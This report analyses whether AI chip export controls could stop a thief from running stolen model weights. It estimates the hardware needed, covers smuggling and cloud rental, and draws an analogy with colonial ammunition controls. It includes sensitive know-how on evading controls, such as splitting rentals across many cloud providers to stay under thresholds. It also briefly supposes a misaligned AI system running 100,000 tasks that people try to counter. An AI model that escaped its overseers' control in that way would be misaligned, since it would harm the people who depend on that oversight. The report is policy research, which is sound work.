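Working memory holds intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the chips don't have to calculate them again. It used to be a serious obstacle. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the main part of this memory takes 890 bytes per token in DeepSeek's newest model, 437 times less than in its first. For a long coding job of 100,000 tokens, that part now takes 89 megabytes instead of 39 gigabytes. The 128 spare gigabytes in the example would hold three such jobs with the old design and more than 1,400 with the new one. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how close those companies' designs come to this.

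### From one copy to thousands

One copy of a model can handle several conversations at once, because each time the chips read the model's weights, they can use them for all the conversations. But every added conversation slows down the others. In one setup that SemiAnalysis measured, lowering the speed for each user from about 260 to 25 tokens a second raised each chip's total output from about 200 to 5,900 tokens a second.

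The number of chips therefore depends on how fast each task has to run. The most useful published figures come from a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a chip can run at once. Coding agents are AI models that use software tools to work through a programming task in many steps. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the test replays recorded sessions of up to 200 steps and adds agents until they fall below a set speed. NVIDIA reports that, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a minimum of about 30 tokens a second, each H200 supported 1.4 agents and each GB300 supported 57.5. The GB300 is a newer chip that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72.

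Dividing the number of tasks by those rates gives the estimates below. The uses in the last column are rough judgements, because a very capable model could do more with ten tasks than a weaker model could with a thousand.

| Simultaneous tasks | H200 chips | GB300 chips | What this might allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (one server) | Several, to hold the weights | A small team breaking into a few chosen networks |
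| 1,000 | About 720 (90 servers) | 18 (a quarter of a rack) | Attacks on hundreds of organisations, or a large research department |
| 100,000 | About 71,400 | About 1,740 (25 racks) | A commercial service, or a workforce the size of a big company's |

The largest of these would be hard to hide on old chips. By NVIDIA's figures for agents per megawatt, 100,000 tasks would draw about 38 megawatts on the older H200s and 1.6 megawatts on GB300s, not counting cooling and other equipment.

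A thief might well need more chips than this. NVIDIA's setup guide lists only four to ten long tasks at a time on groups of eight or sixteen chips, though at a higher speed of 50 tokens a second. That is about one task per chip at best, even though some of those groups use the GB200, a close relative of the GB300. The figure of 57.5 agents per chip depends on a full rack and a lot of expert tuning, so someone with eight new chips probably could not run 460 agents. DeepSeek's model also comes with public instructions, whereas a thief who had not stolen the developer's software too would need somebody to write a program to run an unfamiliar design. That program would probably be slow at first.

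The H200 figure could also be too low. Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself, whereas NVIDIA tuned the GB300s, and Artificial Analysis expects that an expert could get better performance from the H200s.

Short conversations need much less hardware than coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* reports about 52 simultaneous chats at 26 tokens a second on H200s, and about 117 at half that speed. It does not state the number of chips, but the totals are consistent with one server of eight. The same figures imply that the server costs around $10 an hour, so the cost would stop few thieves who could find someone to supply the chips.

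Larger models are much harder to run on old chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which is too much for one H200 server. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that chips of the H200's generation struggle to serve it at all. The cloud company Northflank says Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use. NVIDIA found that, for the same electricity, the GB300 processed up to 15 times as many tokens as the H200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but about 80 times as many on Kimi K3. If the best secret models are this large, a thief with old chips would be at a much greater disadvantage than the table suggests.

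New chips will reduce these numbers further. In NVIDIA's own preview tests, its Vera Rubin system processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when each user received 160 tokens a second.

### Lower precision and smaller models

A thief who is short of memory can round the weights so that each takes less space. At half a byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on four H200s instead of eight. The *Kimi K2.5* page lists a version with 1.8 bits per parameter that takes about 247 gigabytes and would fit on two.

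Rounding introduces errors, which are usually small at four bits (half a byte) but can become serious at two. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it rounded many of the weights to four bits during the later stages of training, so the model could adjust to the loss of precision. A thief who rounds a finished model without further training would normally lose more quality. If the developer has already rounded the weights to four bits, as DeepSeek did with many of its weights, the thief can no longer make the easiest saving.

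Using a smaller model saves more computing power. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the Pro version. A blog post, *2x GH200 for LLM inference, Part 2*, describes running it on a workstation with two chips of the H200's generation, at up to 193 tokens a second for one user. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the small model reasoned about as well as the large one when it had more time to think, but it knew fewer facts and did worse on the most difficult agent tasks. The extra thinking uses more tokens, which cancels part of the saving.

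The gap between smaller and larger models is closing quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which DeepSeek published in September 2026, reports that the new model roughly matched V4-Pro before the final stages of training, with about a third as many parameters in its main network. The new model still trailed much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

But a thief can't turn a large stolen model into a small one just by editing the file. DeepSeek trained its small models separately. The thief could train a small model to imitate the stolen one, but this would require chips to run the large model and more to train the small one. Someone satisfied with a small model could download one legally.

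### Harms that need little hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined what people could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. At four bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied real campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images. Puri broke each campaign into pieces such as posts, emails and pictures, and measured the computing power needed to generate them on a V100, an old NVIDIA chip. Puri then simulated each campaign many times, varying assumptions such as model size and post length. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could supply enough computing power for even the highest estimate for every campaign.

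One of the cases was a network of automated accounts that made some 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to five million tokens, which a single task running at 30 tokens a second would generate in about 46 hours.

The simulation assumed that models this small write well enough to deceive people, which Puri accepts isn't fully proven. Some evidence comes from an experiment Puri cites, in which a model with only seven billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. Small models are also improving. In benchmark data for more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year, although some developers may have trained their models to do well on those tests.

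Stricter limits on computing power would be a poor answer to these harms. Puri also measured ordinary work, such as predicting protein shapes and transcribing phone calls, and found that it used more computing power than the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop the ordinary work. Puri does think limits can restrain harms that get worse with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones.

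None of the campaigns required a stolen model. Theft matters more for work that small open models still do badly, such as difficult research or breaking into well-defended networks. This work also takes the most hardware.

### Stopped or slowed

Someone with only a home computer could not make practical use of a large stolen model. They might get it to produce a few words a minute, but that is far too slow for an agent that has to read and write tens of thousands of tokens. They could still commit fraud with a small open model.

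A group with one H200 server could use the stolen model, but only slowly. If each task takes eight hours and the server runs 11 at a time, it would finish 1,000 tasks in about 30 days, compared with eight hours for a group with 90 servers. Criminals looking for weaknesses in many companies' software could probably wait a month, though some companies would fix the weaknesses in the meantime. The one server would need more than eight years for 100,000 tasks, so a shortage of chips would stop anyone who wanted to sell the stolen model to the public or use it in place of a large workforce.

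A government or company that already had tens of thousands of suitable chips could run the stolen model on that scale, but it would have to take them away from other work. A chip shortage would mainly increase the amount of other work it had to give up.

Delay would be a much bigger problem for people trying to use a captured model against a misaligned AI system. If that system already ran 100,000 tasks at once, their one server could run about one task for every 9,000 the system ran.

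## Can governments keep AI chips from someone who has stolen a model?

Someone who has stolen a large model but has no suitable chips must buy them, smuggle them or rent time on somebody else's. Governments have tried to restrict all three, mainly to slow China's AI industry rather than to stop thieves.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling chips. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share. Compute is detectable, because large AI systems need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance. Only a few companies can make the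 best chips.

This argument is strongest for large systems. One server of eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens, so its electricity use would be unlikely to reveal it. Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls. That exemption makes sense for almost everyone who owns a few chips, but it would probably also cover a thief with one server.

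### The chip supply chain

NVIDIA and a few other companies design AI chips with specialised software, most of it from American suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. It prints their circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project very fine patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. South Korean and American companies supply the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Other firms build the finished chips into servers, and cloud companies buy many of the servers and rent them out.

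ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA are chokepoints because their customers can't easily replace them. A government with influence over these companies can limit how many new chips reach a country, but it has much less control once dealers have sold the servers containing them. A thief could run one copy of a large model on eight AI chips, and NVIDIA will produce about 6 million in 2026, according to an estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

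### Licences and performance thresholds

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence for any chip above a set level of performance, but BIS has repeatedly struggled to decide how to measure performance. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the think tank CSIS, finds that the original rule relied too much on the speed of the links between chips. NVIDIA sold Chinese customers chips with slower links, and developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

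BIS tightened the thresholds in 2023, and NVIDIA designed another chip for China, the H20. By one estimate, it has a sixth of the H200's processing power. But its memory is nearly as fast, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 4.8, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a model can generate text. So a threshold based on processing power does more to stop people from training models than from running stolen ones.

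The United States also restricts chipmaking equipment and design software. According to CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, the aim is to stop Chinese manufacturers from making advanced chips themselves. These limits take years to have much effect, but they are easier to enforce than limits on chips. A lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular support from its manufacturer, so it would be very hard to smuggle and keep running.

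### H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing rules for the H200 and similar chips. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. Buyers had to check who was using the chips and prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips also had to pass through a laboratory in the United States so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Some researchers thought the policy would let Chinese companies buy nearly a million H200s.

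In July an American official told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first deliveries to the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

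NVIDIA then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, enough to run a large stolen model on more than 100,000 tasks at once.

In November NVIDIA announced that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries because it wanted to build demand for Chinese chips. The sales could resume, since Jensen Huang, who had argued for them for years, was back as NVIDIA's chief executive by early December.

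### Rented computers

A customer who rents computing power can use a chip without importing it. For nearly twenty years the United States did not treat such rentals as exports, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Tang and Tran describe cloud rental as the easiest way for restricted companies to get round limits on physical chips.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power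 to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the limit works out at

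12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips.

Those H200s could run about 1,060 coding agents at 1.4 per chip, the benchmark figure from Artificial Analysis. NVIDIA's newer GB300 has a TPP of roughly 60,000, so about 200 fit under the limit. They could run about 11,500 agents at 57.5 per chip, the figure for expertly tuned racks. The limit therefore allows about ten times as many agents on the newer chips, because it is based on arithmetic rather than useful output.

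Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that dealers will pass them on. Most buyers with American parent companies are exempt. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already needed a licence wherever they were.

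The same rule removed a control on the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The requirement would have done little to deter someone who was already stealing the weights, but without it, chips are the main thing that American export law can keep from a thief.

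The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over cloud computing, but the bill still needs to pass the Senate and be signed by the president. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter of 4 December (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), still lists it among the laws that may be coming. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are, was also going through Congress in April.

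### Checking where chips are

A chip could prove its rough location by answering a coded message from a computer at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. It may be closer, since cables do not run straight and equipment adds delays. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because he can't speed up the signal.

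NVIDIA has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, though apparently only for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. The software does not let NVIDIA switch a chip off. Tang and Tran report that early versions of the technology are accurate to within a few hundred miles, so they can place a chip near a border in the wrong country. The specialists they consulted saw it as a way to decide which chips to investigate, since inspectors could not visit them all.

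This would help against smuggling, but not against a thief who rents a chip that is where its owner says it is. To catch him, the cloud company would have to find out who he was or what he was running.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggling estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares the two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, that would be about 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips.

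Smuggling could explain a gap like this, because smugglers might hide the destination from Malaysian officials but have less reason to lie when the servers reach China. But customs records often disagree for innocent reasons. For instance, servers made in Malaysia might travel through a third country. Some of the servers also may not have contained AI chips.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

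Nanos and colleagues give a much higher total, saying that, according to their data, restricted NVIDIA chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its supporting equipment, draws 2 kilowatts, that is about 750,000 chips, nearly twelve times the estimate from the Malaysian records. Those records cover only one route and two years, so both estimates could be roughly right.

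*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This figure combines illegal imports with rentals, many of which broke no clear rule at the time, so it is a better measure of how many foreign chips Chinese companies can use than of how many have been smuggled.

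*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers to trace the routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. It also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. This is evidently Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm with close links to China. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed rented NVIDIA servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US authorities are investigating whether it also smuggled some into China.

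In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company.

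At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. That is a small part of China's supply, but it is seven times the roughly 720 H200s a thief would need to run 1,000 tasks at once. So a smuggling operation too small to affect the competition between the United States and China could still equip a dangerous criminal group.

### Huawei's chips

China also makes its own AI chips, mainly through Huawei. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, a quarter as many as NVIDIA. Its latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the processing speed of NVIDIA's B300, so Huawei's output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of NVIDIA's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the lithography machines it needs to make denser chips, and Chinese replacements are unlikely before then.

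Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite pictures to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, with the processing power of 81,000 NVIDIA H100s (90 per cent range: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

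That is a serious disadvantage for developing new models, but much less of one for using a stolen model. If Huawei's chips ran the stolen model as efficiently as H200s, the chips in Horinger's main estimate could run about 113,000 coding agents, and even those at the low end of the range could run 50,000.

Huawei's software has improved too. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already handles substantial customer traffic on Ascend 950s. In a two-hour sample, its V4.1-Flash model generated about 138 tokens a second for each stream, after prompts that averaged 98,000 tokens. The servers had already processed most of the prompt text for earlier requests, so a new user with different prompts would wait longer for an answer to begin.

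DeepSeek has published the code it uses for this, but a thief would still have to adapt it to the stolen model.

Huawei does not yet make enough chips for its customers in China, so in September it shelved a plan to sell them worldwide (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, though they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. But on 1 December TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing to customers abroad. Those customers can rent advanced chips from a company that has little reason to help enforce American rules.

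### The dispute over effectiveness

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips somewhat like the material for nuclear weapons, by recording where each chip is, inspecting data centres and building in features that could disable a chip in the wrong place. The main purpose is to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. Against rival states, they rely more on deterrence, including the threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project. They also call for better security for model weights, so chip controls would be a second barrier if that security failed.

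Keeping chips from terrorists is a more modest goal than holding back all of China, but in some ways it is harder, because a terrorist group might need only one server, while a state needs huge numbers of chips to compete with American companies. The comparison with nuclear material is also weak, because people can rent AI chips by the hour, unlike enriched uranium.

Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie are much more sceptical of hardware controls. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) they argue that Chinese companies both obtain restricted chips and use better software to get more out of permitted ones. Their main example is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which they link to the H20. This is good evidence that a performance threshold does not stop a capable company from working on advanced AI, but weaker evidence that the controls did nothing, because Tencent might have done more with better chips.

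Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Smuggling has weakened the controls, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computing power. According to the article, export controls do limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model.

DeepSeek's success shows that a company with limited chips can develop a good model, but running a stolen model is a different task. If the stolen model includes efficiency gains, such as V4.1-Flash's smaller working memory, the thief benefits from them too.

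Chatham House recommends combining several kinds of control, including checks on cloud customers and limits on what people can ask a model. Limits on questions would not stop a thief, who can remove them from the stolen copy. Checks on cloud customers would be more useful, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, while a chip is hard to recall after it is sold.

Tang and Tran explain that if a rule applies only above a certain amount of computing power, customers could avoid such checks by splitting their work among many small rentals. Some of the specialists consulted for the memo thought thresholds might have to be ten times lower to catch someone who used ten separate clusters. Linking those rentals would mean collecting more data about all customers, including researchers and small companies with nothing to hide.

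This problem is worse when someone runs a stolen model than when they train a new one. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so splitting them up makes the work much slower. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a group that wanted 90 servers could rent three from each of 30 companies and give each server different tasks.

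Closing one route can also push people towards another. If cloud rental becomes harder, Tang and Tran expect more companies to buy or smuggle chips. Beijing can use American restrictions as a reason to favour Huawei, and it has reportedly told some buyers of foreign chips to buy Chinese ones as well. Tang and Tran also point out that the United States has never settled whether it wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or just influence how they develop. People who disagree about whether the controls work are often judging them by different goals.

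### States, companies and small groups

Chip controls could not stop the Chinese government from using a stolen model. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026, and China also has many NVIDIA chips. The controls can still make the theft less valuable, because Chinese developers are already short of chips and would have to take some from other work to run the model. The shortage could also delay a very large operation, because engineers would first have to move the model to Huawei's hardware.

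A state with no advanced chip industry, such as North Korea, is in a weaker position. It could probably get a few hundred chips through smugglers or front companies, enough for large-scale espionage or theft. It would have great difficulty getting tens of thousands without help from China or another major supplier.

The controls should work best against a Chinese company that wants to sell a service based on a stolen model. It would need a lot of computing power for years, and a large data centre is hard to hide. The new rule on remote access, if enforced, could cut the company off from much of its foreign capacity. It would then have to compete with DeepSeek and others for Huawei's limited supply of chips. A company in the United States or most allied countries could buy the chips legally, so the greater risk to it would be a lawsuit or prosecution over the theft.

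Current controls do very little against a small group. The remote-access rule does not apply to groups outside the listed countries, and even a Chinese criminal group would stay far below a limit of 758 H200s. Renting a server with eight H200s costs around $10 an hour. American data centres are starting to retire their H200s, which should make second-hand servers easier to find. Stricter identity checks would stop careless thieves and make others pay for false papers or a middleman, but a group able to steal a leading company's model could probably manage that.

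## Where does the comparison between ammunition and AI chips hold, and where does it fail?

Controls on ammunition and controls on AI chips rest on the same argument:

1. A captured gun or a stolen AI model does nothing without a further input.
2. One side controls that input.
3. The other side cannot make it, buy it or find a substitute.
4. So the captured gun or stolen model is useless.

The argument also depends on the captors having no stock of their own. The Zulu took hundreds of thousands of cartridges at Isandlwana, so they could have kept firing their new rifles for a while even if Britain had controlled every other cartridge in the world. A thief who already owns suitable chips is in an even better position.

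The comparison is only about supply. Colonised peoples were resisting conquest, often by the same governments that kept cartridges from them. Someone who steals model weights may have no such justification and may only want money.

The table applies the argument to two wars and two kinds of thief.

| | Filipinos with Spanish rifles | Boers with British rifles | Thief who needs one server | Thief who needs 100,000 tasks at once |
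|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a further input? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the opponent control it? | Mostly, through a blockade | No, British convoys carried it within reach | Hardly, because many companies rent out chips | Partly, through chipmakers and large data centres |
| Is there another source? | Refilled cartridges | Captured cartridges | Older or smuggled chips | Very few |
| Result | Weaker fire | Rifles kept firing | Slow use | Probably no use, unless a state helps |

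The need for a further input is beyond dispute in all four cases. The argument usually fails because people find another source.

### Cartridges run out, chips keep working

A force that has 250 rounds per rifle and fires 50 of them in each battle runs out after five battles. A thief running a stolen model on one server of eight H200 chips, with 11 eight-hour tasks at a time, could finish 33 tasks a day, or about 12,000 a year and some 60,000 if the server lasted five years. A shortage of chips therefore limits how fast the thief can use the model, but running it doesn't use up the chips as firing uses up ammunition.

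Chips wear out, but slowly enough that companies can plan for it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the chips stay in use for several years.

A server does use up electricity. One that draws ten kilowatts uses 87,600 kilowatt-hours in a year, which would cost about $13,000 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government could not easily deny one customer that much electricity without knowing who the customer was.

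Rented chips are more like ammunition than purchased chips are, because the customer pays by the hour and the supplier can cut him off. His work then stops at once, while a rifleman who loses his supply can still fire the cartridges he has left. But the customer still has the model weights and can try another cloud company.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a scheme that would make purchased chips more like cartridges too. Each chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic signature, a code that only an authorised body can produce. If a signature lasted 30 days, a smuggled server could complete at most 990 of the eight-hour tasks before it shut down. They think suppliers could add this requirement through firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, without redesigning the hardware. But a smuggler probably wouldn't install the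 update on chips he already had, so at first the scheme would mainly affect new ones.

### One theft is enough

Sastry and colleagues point out that two people cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time. Rifles were limited in the same way. At Annual, Rif fighters had to capture a rifle for every man they wanted to arm, and Spain lost each rifle they gained. An AI model's weights, however, can be copied, so a thief who takes them once can load them onto as many servers as he can find while the company goes on using its own copy.

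Copying also makes it easier to get round a shortage of chips. A man without cartridges could give his rifle to a friend who had some, but then he no longer had the rifle. A thief without chips can give stolen model weights to ten groups and keep a copy, and the controls fail if just one of those groups has a server.

A government also cannot confiscate model weights as the Cape Colony tried to confiscate guns, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. This is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues consider the public release of a dangerous model potentially far worse than its theft by a rival superpower. They think protecting weights from the most capable states is implausible, and would focus on guarding against terrorists and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons.

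Stealing a model's weights also lets someone skip training, the stage at which chip controls should work best. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the standard size for leading developers this year, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A finished model can run on one server with eight chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, the popular comparison between chips and uranium fails here. Someone who obtains model weights already has the product of all that computing, whereas a bomb design still leaves its holder needing enriched uranium.

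However, stolen weights lose their advantage much faster than guns did. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. If a shortage of chips delayed a thief by four months, the stolen model might be little better than one he could download legally. The same delay would hardly have mattered to a musket owner, whose gun could last for decades.

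The delay would be less useful if the stolen model was unreleased, since such a model could be much further ahead. An old model also does not lose abilities. If it could break into a badly maintained network in January, it can still do so in May unless somebody has fixed the network.

### Few makers, many owners

The supply of leading AI chips is far more concentrated than the supply of gunpowder was. Before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, at least five works in north-west England made gunpowder specially for Africa, and the Kimbu and people in the western Sudan later made their own. Five companies (NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) designed the chips that provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and some stages of chip manufacturing have only one supplier. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers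 for each type of equipment on a list of nuclear-related goods that governments control.

In this respect an AI chip is more like a primer or a brass case than like powder. No workshop can make a chip from scrap, and the supply of chips is more concentrated than that of primers or cases ever was.

People without AI chips can still make do with ordinary computers, much as gun owners used match heads when they had no percussion caps. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) tested models of up to 80 billion parameters on expensive consumer hardware. Models with 70 billion parameters or more did not fit in a gaming chip's memory, so users had to choose between a less intelligent model and an extremely slow one.

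*Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) ran models using only computers' main processors. A model with 27 billion parameters produced 2.36 tokens a second on a 2022 desktop and 0.62 on an older machine. The first token took 18 seconds on the desktop and 85 on the older machine. In eight hours the desktop could produce about 68,000 tokens, roughly 50,000 words, which is enough to summarise a pile of documents overnight. But a model with a trillion parameters is 37 times as large and would not fit in an ordinary desktop's memory.

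Making a model work on poorer hardware is roughly like converting a flintlock into a matchlock, an even older type of gun that fires with a burning cord. Pawełczak notes that Burton recommended the flintlock partly because its owner could convert it this way if necessary. But a matchlock still shot a full-sized bullet, while a large model on a home computer may be too slow to do its main job.

Rival sellers and old stock did much to undermine the colonial controls. French dealers at Muscat took over business the British had lost, and European armies sold the rifles they no longer wanted.

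Rival sellers have so far been a smaller problem for chip controls than they were for colonial arms controls. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including Huawei's chips, and they are short of chips themselves. The gunmakers of Liège, by contrast, had hundreds of thousands of guns that they could sell only in Africa. If Huawei's production grows, its overseas rentals could become a much larger gap in American controls.

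Old stocks of chips may matter sooner. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the older H100 brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. The world's stock of AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the 720 or so H200s that could run 1,000 tasks at once would be about one 20,000th of that total. A leak that small could still matter, as a small leak of scrapped rifles did on India's frontier.

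Hendrycks and colleagues want officials to verify that companies take obsolete chips out of use, much as Indian arsenals crushed old rifles with steel hammers. Smuggled chips are harder to detect than smuggled uranium because they are not radioactive.

Old chips have a weakness that old rifles did not. A second-hand Martini-Henry rifle fired its cartridge as well in 1910 as in 1880. But if secret AI models keep getting larger, cheap second-hand servers may no longer be able to run the ones thieves most want to steal.

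### Flintlocks and performance thresholds

The Brussels Act let dealers sell flintlocks, and American export rules have let NVIDIA sell weaker chips to China. Both exemptions kept trade going while preserving a gap in quality. Manufacturers adapted their products to the rules in both cases, with Liège workshops converting percussion muskets to flintlocks and NVIDIA designing chips to stay below the American thresholds.

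But the trade powder that the Act permitted could not alone fire the breech-loaders it banned. A chip below a performance threshold can run the same stolen model as a better chip, only more slowly, and the buyer can connect several to make up some of the difference. The Act would have been similar if it had allowed the sale of weak cartridges that still fitted modern rifles.

Chip thresholds also become outdated much faster. The distinction between flintlocks and better guns still mattered in Nigeria in the 1920s, more than thirty years after the Act. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to review chip controls at least once a year, because a threshold can become too strict or too loose. They suggest that the controls may determine when people get a capability rather than whether they get it.

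*Sovereign by necessity?* similarly argues that a determined state without access to the leading AI models can always build last year's model, but that its opponents may have a better one. Many Africans under the Brussels Act were in much the same position, though their guns were decades behind.

### When a government denies chips to a thief

Chip controls can be worthwhile even if the thief can still use the model, because they can leave him slower than his opponents. If he runs 11 tasks at a time to look for flaws in companies' software, the developer he robbed could run thousands and find the same flaws first. At the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. But extra computing power helps only if somebody uses it to look for the flaws and the companies install the fixes in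 time.

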